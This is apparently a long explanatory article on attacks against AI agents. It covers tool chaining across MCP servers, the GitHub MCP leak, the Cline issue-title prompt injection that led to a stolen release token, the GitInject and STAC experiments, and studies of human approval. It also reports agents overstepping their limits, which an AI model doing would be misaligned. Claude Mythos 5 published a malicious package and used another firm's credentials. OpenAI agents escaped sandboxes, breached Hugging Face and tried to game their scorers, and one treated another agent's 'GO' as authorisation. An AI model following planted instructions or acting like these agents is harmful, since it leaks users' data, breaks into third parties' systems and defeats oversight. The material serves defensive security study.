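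Only two servers offered all three abilities on their own, so an attacker usually has to combine tools from different servers. Two individual tools also had all three abilities, and one of them runs any command it receives. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have a command tool built in, so they can read, collect and send before their user connects anything, unless a sandbox or a rule prevents it.

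To test whether usable tools could be combined into working attacks, Zhao and colleagues also built ten chains. Nine randomly combined popular tools from different servers, and one used tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. They ran each chain ten times in the Cursor editor, with automatic model selection on and approval switched off. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 runs succeeded. The chain that never worked was meant to make the agent scrape a web page, look up a work plan and publish the plan as the name of a music collection. The researchers think the three tools were too unrelated for the model to use them together.

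MCP allows these attacks, but how often they succeed depends heavily on the model. The researchers ran one chain in five products, with three wordings of the planted text and up to seven models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all 75 attempts each, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75 runs and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60. Zero successes in 75 runs is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%, and nobody had tuned the planted text to the models that resisted it. Even so, the results fit poorly with the researchers' claim that the weakness does not come from the models themselves.

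### Twelve reviews and sixty routes

Suppose a company reviews each tool before connecting it to an agent, and approves five that read outside content, four that read private data and three that send data out. All twelve reviews may be correct. But an attacker can come in through any tool in the first group, collect data with any in the second and send it out through any in the third. That makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 three-step routes, none of which the company has reviewed.

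Adding a fourth sending tool requires one more review but creates 20 more routes. The number of reviews grows with the total number of tools, while the number of routes grows with the product of the number of tools of each type. The confirmed tools in the census would form about 37.6 million routes. No one installs all these tools, and many of the routes would fail as the music collection did, but an attacker needs only one that works.

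Checking each call as the agent makes it can fail for the same reason. Reading a private file is harmless if the contents go nowhere, and so is sending an email that contains nothing private. But if the agent reads the file and then emails its contents, the two calls together are a leak, though they may be harmless in the reverse order. A check that looks only at the kind of call cannot distinguish these cases. It would also have to take into account what the agent had read earlier and whether any of it was in the email.

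Reviewing tools one at a time would be more useful if reviewers recorded what each tool can do (read outside content, read private data or send data out) instead of whether it is safe. Twelve such labels are enough to list all 60 routes, and a harness could use them to stop a chain partway. But ordinary work takes the same routes. An agent that answers customers' emails reads a stranger's message, looks up the customer's account and sends a reply. A theft can use the same tools in the same order and differ only in what the reply contains or who receives it.

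Labels can also miss chains in which no single source is private. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to MCP systems, includes an agent that works out a private fact from several innocuous sources. For example, an agent might combine someone's public posts, a shared calendar and a delivery notice, and conclude that their house will be empty next week.

### The GitHub leak of May 2025

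Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a complete chain inside one widely used server. GitHub stores code in repositories, which can be public or private. Its official MCP server lets an agent work with the repositories its user can open, and anyone can file an issue on a public one.

Two of the security company's researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up an account with a small public Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They then filed an issue on the game, complaining that its author deserved more recognition and asking for details about the author and their other projects. Acting as the owner, they asked Claude Opus 4, running in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues.

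The agent read the issue and the private repositories, then proposed a change to the public game through a GitHub pull request, which anyone could see because the game's repository was public. The pull request contained the name of a private project, the owner's salary and their plan to move to South America.

In his note on the finding, *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out "the lethal trifecta". He had worried about people combining several MCP servers that each supplied one part, but GitHub's server supplied all three.

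The server's code worked as GitHub intended, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not fix the problem with a patch. The agent had access to far more than its task needed. If its key had given access only to the game's repository, the agent would have found nothing private to publish.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs says that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Users who kept confirmation on would have seen requests to list issues, read files and propose a change, which are all normal steps in dealing with an issue. The proposed change was the first clear sign of trouble, and only to someone who read its text before approving it.

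Invariant Labs, which sells tools against such attacks, says the vulnerability affects any agent using the server, whatever the model. The attack could be attempted against any of these agents, but the company demonstrated it on one model and gave no success rate. *MCP-38* appears to describe the same case as a real attack by outsiders in early 2025, but Invariant Labs describes a demonstration on repositories its researchers had created.

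### Chains that a user builds

An agent's own user can also build a harmful chain. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the compressed copy contains everything, and finally to clear out all the old compressed files. Each request looks routine, but after the last one no copy of the document remains.

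The researchers, mostly at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, had language models write such attacks automatically. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm. Another ran the calls in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office, to make sure they worked. A third wrote the user messages leading up to the final step. This produced 483 cases. An attacking model then had up to three messages to get the agent under test to make the final call.

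The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across eight agents, and more than 90% of the time against seven of them. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and six open-weight models, none newer than mid-2025.

This figure does not measure indirect prompt injection, which Li and colleagues left for future work. Their attacker is the user, whose requests the agent is supposed to carry out. The attacker knows the whole environment, including its data, and fabricates the earlier turns of the conversation. The agent under test therefore reads a false record of having compressed the document and deleted the original. Li and colleagues reply that an insider or someone who stole an account could have the same knowledge, and that some agent software accepts old message logs as context. Those situations are real, but they involve an agent that several people share or whose account someone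 has stolen. We can learn little from them about an agent that reads a hostile web page for an honest user.

The success rate was lower in two of the researchers' own comparisons. In the first, they removed the invented history from 390 of the cases and sent a single request for the harmful final step. The success rate on GPT-4.1 fell from 95.1% to 72.8%, so the history helped, but the agent usually took the harmful step without it. In the second, the attacker knew only the descriptions of the tools and had to discover the rest. Against GPT-4.1 with real MCP tools for files and web browsing, 35.5% of the attacks succeeded on a set of 32 tasks, or 12.5% when the attacker had no prepared chain.

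It is also debatable how often an agent should refuse such requests. People are entitled to delete their own files, and an agent that resisted clearing out old archives would be annoying. But users could reasonably expect it to notice that one archive holds the only copy of a document, and to tell them.

Instructing GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation helped only briefly. It cut the success rate on the attacker's first message from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third message the rate was back at 86.7%. Attacks were less successful when the attacker could read the defence. The attacking model then argued its way around the instruction instead of letting the conversation move gradually towards the final step, which made the agent more likely to refuse.

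*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against both hostile users and planted text in a single benchmark of 644 cases. The user-led attacks follow the STAC method and run for up to 20 turns. Some planted-text attacks put the whole hostile task into a single message, while others spread it over several tool results and invent intermediate steps to connect it to the user's task. For example, if the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants the agent to send an email, the spread-out version first gives the agent a reason to search the mailbox.

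| Model | Chain led by the user | Injection in one message | Injection spread over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.6% | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.9% | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 62.5% | 79.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every injected task but went along with nearly three-quarters of the chains that its user led. Part of that gap is intentional, because the user outranks a tool result. But splitting the task into harmless-looking calls also made a difference. When a hostile user tried to persuade the same model to do the undivided task, the attack succeeded 27.2% of the time.

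The GPT-5.1 row matters more for unattended agents. Spreading the planted text over several steps made it about ten times as effective, so a model that nearly always rejects a blunt injection may still follow a gradual one. The percentages are consistent with a set of 144 injection cases. If so, the absence of any successful injection against Claude is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

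Neither benchmark includes a model released in 2026. Li and colleagues list newer tests built on the same idea, including one from May 2026 that splits a security flaw across separate coding tasks and one from June that combines individually harmless skills.

### When one tool's output becomes another tool's command

All these attacks require the model to make a bad decision, but some chains fail without one because a program treats data from one tool as a command for the next. This usually happens in a shell, the program that runs typed commands, where certain characters have special meanings. If an agent copies a file name or web address from a tool result into a shell command, and a stranger chose that text, part of it may run as a command even though the agent meant only to open a file.

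The usual remedy is to pass the value separately from the command, as with databases, but agents make the mistake easier to repeat. A search tool's developer has no reason to clean its results for a shell, because the results are meant for reading, and a shell tool's developer can't reject unusual commands, because the tool is meant to run any command. The model joins the two during the task, in a combination that perhaps neither developer has tested.

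Shen and colleagues describe a serious flaw of this kind in mcp-remote, a program that connects agents to remote MCP servers. When mcp-remote asked for the address of a server's login page, a hostile server could reply with text that made the user's computer run a command. The flaw affected hundreds of thousands of developers' installations. The attack took place during connection setup, before the model made any decisions, so training the model to resist injection would not have helped.

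Hostile text can also combine with a command tool in the way Zhao and colleagues describe for theft. They outline two variants that they have not yet studied at scale. In one, a message in a shared chat leads the agent to run a command that gives the attacker control of the machine. In the other, the message leads the agent to change a file that the computer runs at the start of every session, so the attacker keeps access after the agent has finished.

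### Chains that no attacker planted

An agent can also create a harmful chain by itself while trying to finish what its user asked for. In one of several cases in Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and searched for other credentials. The search only read files and settings, and Claude Code normally allows file reads without review because they change nothing. The danger came in the next step, when the agent could use a key that its owner had issued for another job.

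In another case, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computing cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Neither tool was at fault. The agent made the error when it guessed which listed job to delete, and that job could have belonged to somebody else. The log also records an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to make structural changes to a live database.

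In 2026 chains like these reached other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted a fictional company. The prompt described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercise. The model found setup instructions that named a software package missing from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package under that name so that the fictional company's machines would install it.

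The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The company was not part of the exercise, and the model had no prior information about it.

In July, Anthropic first explained the incident as closer to a failure of the test environment than of the model, which had said that it believed everything was simulated. The company has since withdrawn much of that explanation. Its later assessment attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, meaning that the model explained away signs that the internet was real. Anthropic's researchers restarted the run from various points and changed the evidence given to the model. Making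 it clearer that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

They also showed individual tool results from the run to fresh copies of the same model, without the preceding steps. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. In the GitHub leak, each step looked innocent and only the whole chain revealed the harm. Here the earlier steps made the real system harder to recognise, because they had already led the model to a different explanation.

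Anthropic then rebuilt the scenario as a real simulation and ran newer models in it. In the company's own tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not carry over to real systems. All the models in the original incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to released models.

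The largest incident involved many agents. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, which were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes could reach one shared service, an internal store for software packages. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. The store had internet access, and the agents got online by exploiting security flaws in it. Agents that were stuck on their tasks looked for the solutions, and some broke into Hugging Face.

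SC Media reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached private repositories and credentials. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data. Its monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

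OpenAI names several causes. Training had rewarded the main model for cheating by probing its surroundings, and the model did this more often as training went on. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also left off safeguards that it applies to its products. In its own later test, the usual ChatGPT harness and system prompt made the model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the warning did not reach the people who handled the first security response in July.

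The evaluation organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' conduct independently, though OpenAI set the period they examined, 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the result. OpenAI says this effort was pointless because its version of the scorer did not make the check that many agents were trying to get past.

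Other companies had similar cases. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that in May a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test that was supposed to be offline. A Meta model exploited another company's service and changed its internal systems, also after a mistake in the test setup. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their controls or otherwise affected them.

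One exchange in the OpenAI incident resembles a prompt injection, although no attacker wrote the text. An agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that its task did not cover a real company, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The second agent had no more right to give permission than a stranger's web page. Other agents read the same board, concluded that the work was unethical and declined to take part.

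## The Cline case, from an issue title to an unauthorised software release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers set up an unattended agent to answer new issues on the project's GitHub repository. Whenever anyone opened an issue, GitHub Actions, the service that runs a repository's automated jobs, started Claude Code to read it and respond. The security researcher Adnan Khan later showed how an attacker could use an issue title to get Cline's release credentials. Eight weeks after the maintainers set up the agent, somebody released a version of Cline that they had not approved.

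### From the title to the credentials

By default, the component that runs Claude Code in GitHub Actions starts only for people with write access to the repository. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that Cline had turned this check off and had let the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, execute any command. The job inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's prompt, so text written by a stranger appeared among the maintainers' instructions.

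Khan copied the repository and tested an issue title that posed as a tool error and asked the agent to install a helper package before continuing. The agent complied in every attempt. npm, the standard installer and public registry for JavaScript packages, ran any install script in a package, so the agent executed the attacker's code without seeing it. The package's address pointed to Cline's own repository, which was possible because GitHub makes a change in a copy of a repository reachable through the original's address, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains.

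That code would have run on a temporary machine with little access. The job could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change Cline's code and held no release credentials. The cache connected the job to the release process. Jobs store downloaded packages there so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. At the time, any job on a repository's main branch could read and write the same cache, even if the job didn't need it.

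A job cannot overwrite a cache entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 GB. Since November 2025 it had done so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real entries, then store altered packages under the same names.

Cline's nightly release job started at about 2 am UTC and loaded its packages from that cache. Altered packages would have run inside a job that held the tokens for publishing Cline on npm and two marketplaces for editor extensions. The production release job did not use the cache, and Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases. But the nightly tokens could publish production versions too. The marketplaces tied each token to a publisher, and Cline published both versions under one name. On npm, both versions were releases of the same package.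 Anyone who stole a nightly token could therefore publish a production version from their own computer without that approval.

### The unanswered report and the wrong token

Khan reported all this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company's security address again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, according to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026).

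Cline also tried to replace its credentials. It replaced the two marketplace tokens, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked npm's page of tokens for the organisation, which listed none as active but did not include the exposed token. On 10 February an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token.

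At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added install script, which also put OpenClaw on the user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it was published. Earlier releases had come from Cline's automated pipeline with a signed record of their origin, but this one came from a user account and had no such record.

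Cline published a clean version and withdrew 2.3.0 about eight hours after its release. By then npm had recorded roughly 4,000 downloads. A report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) puts Cline's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, which is about 4,300 in eight hours. The release therefore probably reached whoever installed or updated Cline that morning, including automated builds.

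The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith, whose employer sells protection against such attacks, considers its silent installation dangerous because OpenClaw keeps running in the background and can execute commands. Cline reports no theft of user data, though the same script might have installed something much worse.

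SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the intruder got the token. The circumstantial evidence fits Khan's chain. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way characteristic of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan himself had published. But when he disclosed the weakness, Khan wrote that it was unclear whether whoever was responsible had come in through the issue agent. Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done at each step but does not show that the intruder took those steps. The weakness is well documented and the unauthorised release is certain, but the connection between them is only probable.

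### Where one change would have broken the chain

| Link | A change that would have broken it | Was a human checkpoint practical there? |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user can start the agent | Keep the default, which admits only people with write access | Possible, but a maintainer would have to look at each issue first, which is the work the agent was meant to save |
| The issue title enters the prompt | No reliable one, since the agent has to read issues to answer them | No |
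| The agent runs an install command | Allow only file reading and the few GitHub commands that the task needs | No, because issues arrive at all hours and nobody was present |
| The agent's job shares a cache with the release job | Have release jobs download their packages afresh | No, because nobody can inspect a cache full of packages every night |
| Nightly tokens can publish production versions | Publish nightly versions as a separate package, under a separate publisher | Barely, because someone would have to approve every night's build and would see only normal source code |
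| A stolen token still works days later | Revoke the right token, or use credentials that expire within minutes | Yes, if the registry itself holds each new version until a maintainer confirms it |

Snyk sensibly advises developers never to insert a stranger's text directly into a prompt, but following this advice would probably not have stopped this attack. The security company Aikido found in tests that an agent open to all users could almost always be made to leak a privileged token, even when it fetched the hostile text itself with its tools.

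Removing the command tool would have been the easiest change, and it would have barely limited the agent, because sorting issues rarely requires running programs. Rizwan concedes that giving the agent that tool was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since promised that any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access.

Downloading packages afresh would have added a few minutes to the release job. GitHub now blocks this step of the attack by default. Since 26 June 2026, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a job that outsiders can trigger, such as one that starts whenever a stranger opens an issue, can read the main branch's cache but not write to it.

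The production checkpoint failed because it covered only one route to the registry, and the tokens gave access to another. After the Cline incident, npm added staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second factor, such as a code from a phone (InfoQ, *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing*, 2026). An intruder with only a stolen token cannot complete that step. Most projects release production versions rarely enough for a person to approve each one properly. However, maintainers have to opt in to staged publishing.

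Cline chose a different remedy and now publishes on npm only through trusted publishing, in which npm gives a short-lived credential to one named job, so there is no permanent token to steal. That would have stopped an intruder who waited eight days, or even an hour, before publishing. Alone, it would not have stopped altered packages that ran inside the release job while the credential was valid, so Cline also removed the cache from every job that handles release credentials.

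Trusted publishing has since had its own failures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026, an attacker who could already change another project's main branch rewrote its release job and published malware with a valid signed record. The record correctly showed where the package came from, but the attacker had tampered with that source. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm recognised a trusted repository only by its name, so anyone who registered a name that a project had abandoned could publish that project's package. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix in October.

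Version 12 of npm no longer runs install scripts by default. This change would have stopped the OpenClaw script on users' machines, but it would have protected the issue agent less, because an agent that can execute any command can download and run a program in other ways.

### How common the pattern is

Aikido had described the same pattern in early December 2025, about two weeks before Cline set up its agent. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports that automated jobs at five or more Fortune 500 companies put strangers' text into an agent's prompt and gave the agent privileged tools. One of the affected repositories belonged to Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. Its issue agent had no general command tool, but it could print text and view, comment on or edit issues. Aikido tested these tools on a private copy with dummy credentials, and a hidden instruction made the agent write its access keys into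 the issue, which would have been public in the real repository.

Google fixed this within four days. The result also shows a limit of restricting an agent's commands. A short list of allowed commands would have kept Cline's release tokens out of reach, but an agent that can publish text can still leak any secrets available to its own job.

A project's exposure depends mainly on who can start the agent. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* notes that some affected projects let only trusted maintainers start it, while others let anyone who filed an issue do so. The components for Claude Code and Codex check for write access by default, but Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* found ways around the check in projects that had relaxed it to let bots in. The software accepted any account whose name had the ending GitHub gives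 bots, and an outsider can create such an account.

OpenAI responded by changing its code so that projects can name the bots they trust. Anthropic changed its documentation to clarify that the bots a project allows do not need write access. The other popular components that Wiz examined had no built-in check.

Wiz also found that models are worse at protecting secrets that don't look like secrets. Some jobs log in to a cloud service and leave the key in an ordinary file. When Wiz filed an issue asking for an inventory of the project's changes, a Gemini agent printed the contents of one of these files in its log.

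Aikido and Wiz both sell security products and chose their own examples. The best independent count is in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a program that traces whether a stranger's text can reach an AI component or a later script, and ran it on 13,392 automated jobs from 10,792 repositories. It flagged 519 jobs. The researchers reviewed each by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the jobs tested. In 86.5% of the exploitable jobs, the attacker's text could enter through the title or body of an issue.

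Most of these jobs are less dangerous than Cline's was. In 84.5% of them, the weak point was a script that took the model's answer and acted on it, for instance by adding a label. About 62% could lead to a command or tool being run. The researchers prioritised 187 previously unknown cases for disclosure. When they published in May 2026, they had received 26 replies, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed. They had no private way to reach 102 of the 187 projects, so Cline's silence was not unusual.

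OpenAI was one maintainer that did acknowledge the report. Its Codex repository used Codex to label new issues, and any GitHub user could trigger it. In November, Worty and Madder (2026) described in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* how they injected an instruction through an issue, broke out of the agent's sandbox, read secrets from the machine's memory and used cache poisoning to gain control of the pipeline that publishes Codex on npm.

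Developers download that package millions of times a month. The two researchers, who work for the security company Depi, published their findings with OpenAI's consent. Codex had a sandbox, which Cline lacked, but it only delayed the attack.

### The GitInject experiments

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, measured on real infrastructure how often agents fall for an attack, which a count of risky configurations does not show. For each test, the researchers' software created a temporary GitHub repository, installed an AI vendor's published job, submitted the hostile text as an outsider would and let GitHub run everything. It then checked the result, for example whether a secret had appeared in a public comment, and deleted the repository. A second model judged whether a code review had missed a planted flaw, and the researchers checked each verdict.

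Eleven attacks were tested on jobs built around Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline. Of 23 combinations of attack and job, 15 succeeded with at least one model. Each vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. Each test gave the same result in all five runs, but five failures in a row are still consistent with an attack that works up to 43% of the time.

The attacks depended heavily on where the attacker placed the text. In one set, the attacker put it in the description of an issue or pull request. In another, the attacker's pull request included a project instruction file named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. The job copied the pull request's files onto its machine, so the harness loaded the attacker's file before the agent began its review.

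Six of the nine models resisted every attempt to steal data or sway a review through a description, but seven obeyed the instruction file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of attack, while Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the descriptions and obeyed the files. When the Gemini models received the same request for a secret key by each route, it failed every time in the description and worked every time in the file.

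The instruction file could also corrupt the agent's judgement. In one test, the pull request added a security module with a subtle flaw, and its CLAUDE.md included a note to the reviewer that a separate team handled that kind of code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 let the flaw through, although Claude reported it when the file was absent.

GitInject also tested Anthropic's published example of an issue-answering job, unchanged. Like Cline's, the job let any GitHub user trigger it and did not restrict the agent's tools. GitInject's attacks on it through issues all failed with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, whereas Khan's worked every time with Opus 4.5. The models differed, but so did the requests, since GitInject's attacks asked the agent to reveal a token or a list of private repositories, and Khan's asked it to install a tool it supposedly needed. A model may well refuse to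 reveal a secret and still run an install command that looks like preparation for its task.

The researchers also ran comparable attacks in three simulated test environments. AgentDojo, the best of them, predicted failure for 10 of the 14 attacks that worked in reality, and the other two predicted failure for all 14. Real jobs leave credentials in files that the simulations don't contain. AgentDojo also predicted success for 8 of the 55 attacks that GitHub's real restrictions blocked.

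Finally, the team tested defences on the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, and on five ordinary reviews to see whether the agent stayed useful.

| Change to the job | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary reviews still completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's commands | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, such as CLAUDE.md, before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
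| The three changes above together | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted contributors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All four changes | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line of configuration and added no cost in these tests. Two attacks still worked after all three technical changes: a description that persuaded the agent to approve flawed code, and an oversized pull request that cost the owner up to $1.11 each time. Limiting the agent to trusted contributors blocked every attack, but only because all the attacks in the set came from outsiders. It also stops the agent from handling strangers' contributions, which was its purpose.

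The researchers reported the weaknesses they confirmed to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before releasing the attacks, so some of these results may no longer hold for the vendors' current versions. The researchers did not score human approval as a defence. GitHub can require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider triggers. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts and every attack fails. If the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same access as it would have without the approval step.

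## What human approval catches and what it costs

A maintainer who approves a GitHub run decides once, before the agent starts. Coding agents usually ask for approval before individual tool calls, and Anthropic estimates that this leaves developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. These approvals protect developers only if they refuse the calls they should. Two studies from 2026 measured how often people do.

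### The case for a checkpoint

A person is a useful check on a model because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Planted text can hijack a model without hijacking the person who reads its requests for approval, although a hijacked agent can make a request look ordinary. People also know things no program has recorded, such as which branch belongs to a colleague. When the agent in Anthropic's log guessed which cluster job to cancel, its user could probably have spotted a wrong guess from the job's name.

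In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States recommend human control points throughout an agent's work. These include live monitoring with the power to interrupt, "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps", and auditing and reversal afterwards. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced the guidance on 1 May.

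The agencies match the level of approval to an action's stakes. Several agents may jointly approve a moderate-stakes action, but a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval. In an uncertain situation, an agent should by default stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer.

The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Their main recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and build in controls that stop an agent approved for such tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself. An organisation that followed all of this advice would have few high-stakes actions left to approve.

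Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in the Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors. In its companion report on agents, they accept that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. They want people to decide at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and to do so less often for agents that have proved reliable.

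Singapore's framework lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour, and boundaries the user has set. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both told the US standards agency that users who get used to confirmation prompts stop scrutinising them.

### How much people catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study it published in August 2026. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded the tester's answer, and nothing dangerous ran.

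Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
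| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human tester and the reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone would have stopped.

People also did worse on the commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked, but only six of the 116 it missed (5.2%). If the two had made unrelated mistakes, people would have caught about 16 of those 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to catch.

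Testers also refused the dangerous command less often later in a session, about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

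Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it published the study in the post that announced auto mode as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so some may reasonably have treated the test machine as disposable. But knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The study also used only clearly dangerous commands and doesn't report how often the reviewer blocked harmless ones. These limits seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% may be a poor estimate for an engineer protecting a live database that she built.

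Anthropic's data from real work support the same conclusion, though less firmly. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

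Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have given their agents different work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

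People did much better in Yan's August 2026 study of 113 Americans without software backgrounds. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 11 actions that were necessary for the tasks and seven that were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions.

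The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Yan's participants read a plain description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. Seven of Yan's 18 requests overreached, which gave participants a reason to keep looking, but each tester saw one bad command in a whole session. The studies also used different actions, and approval can vary widely by action. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

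### Why people approve

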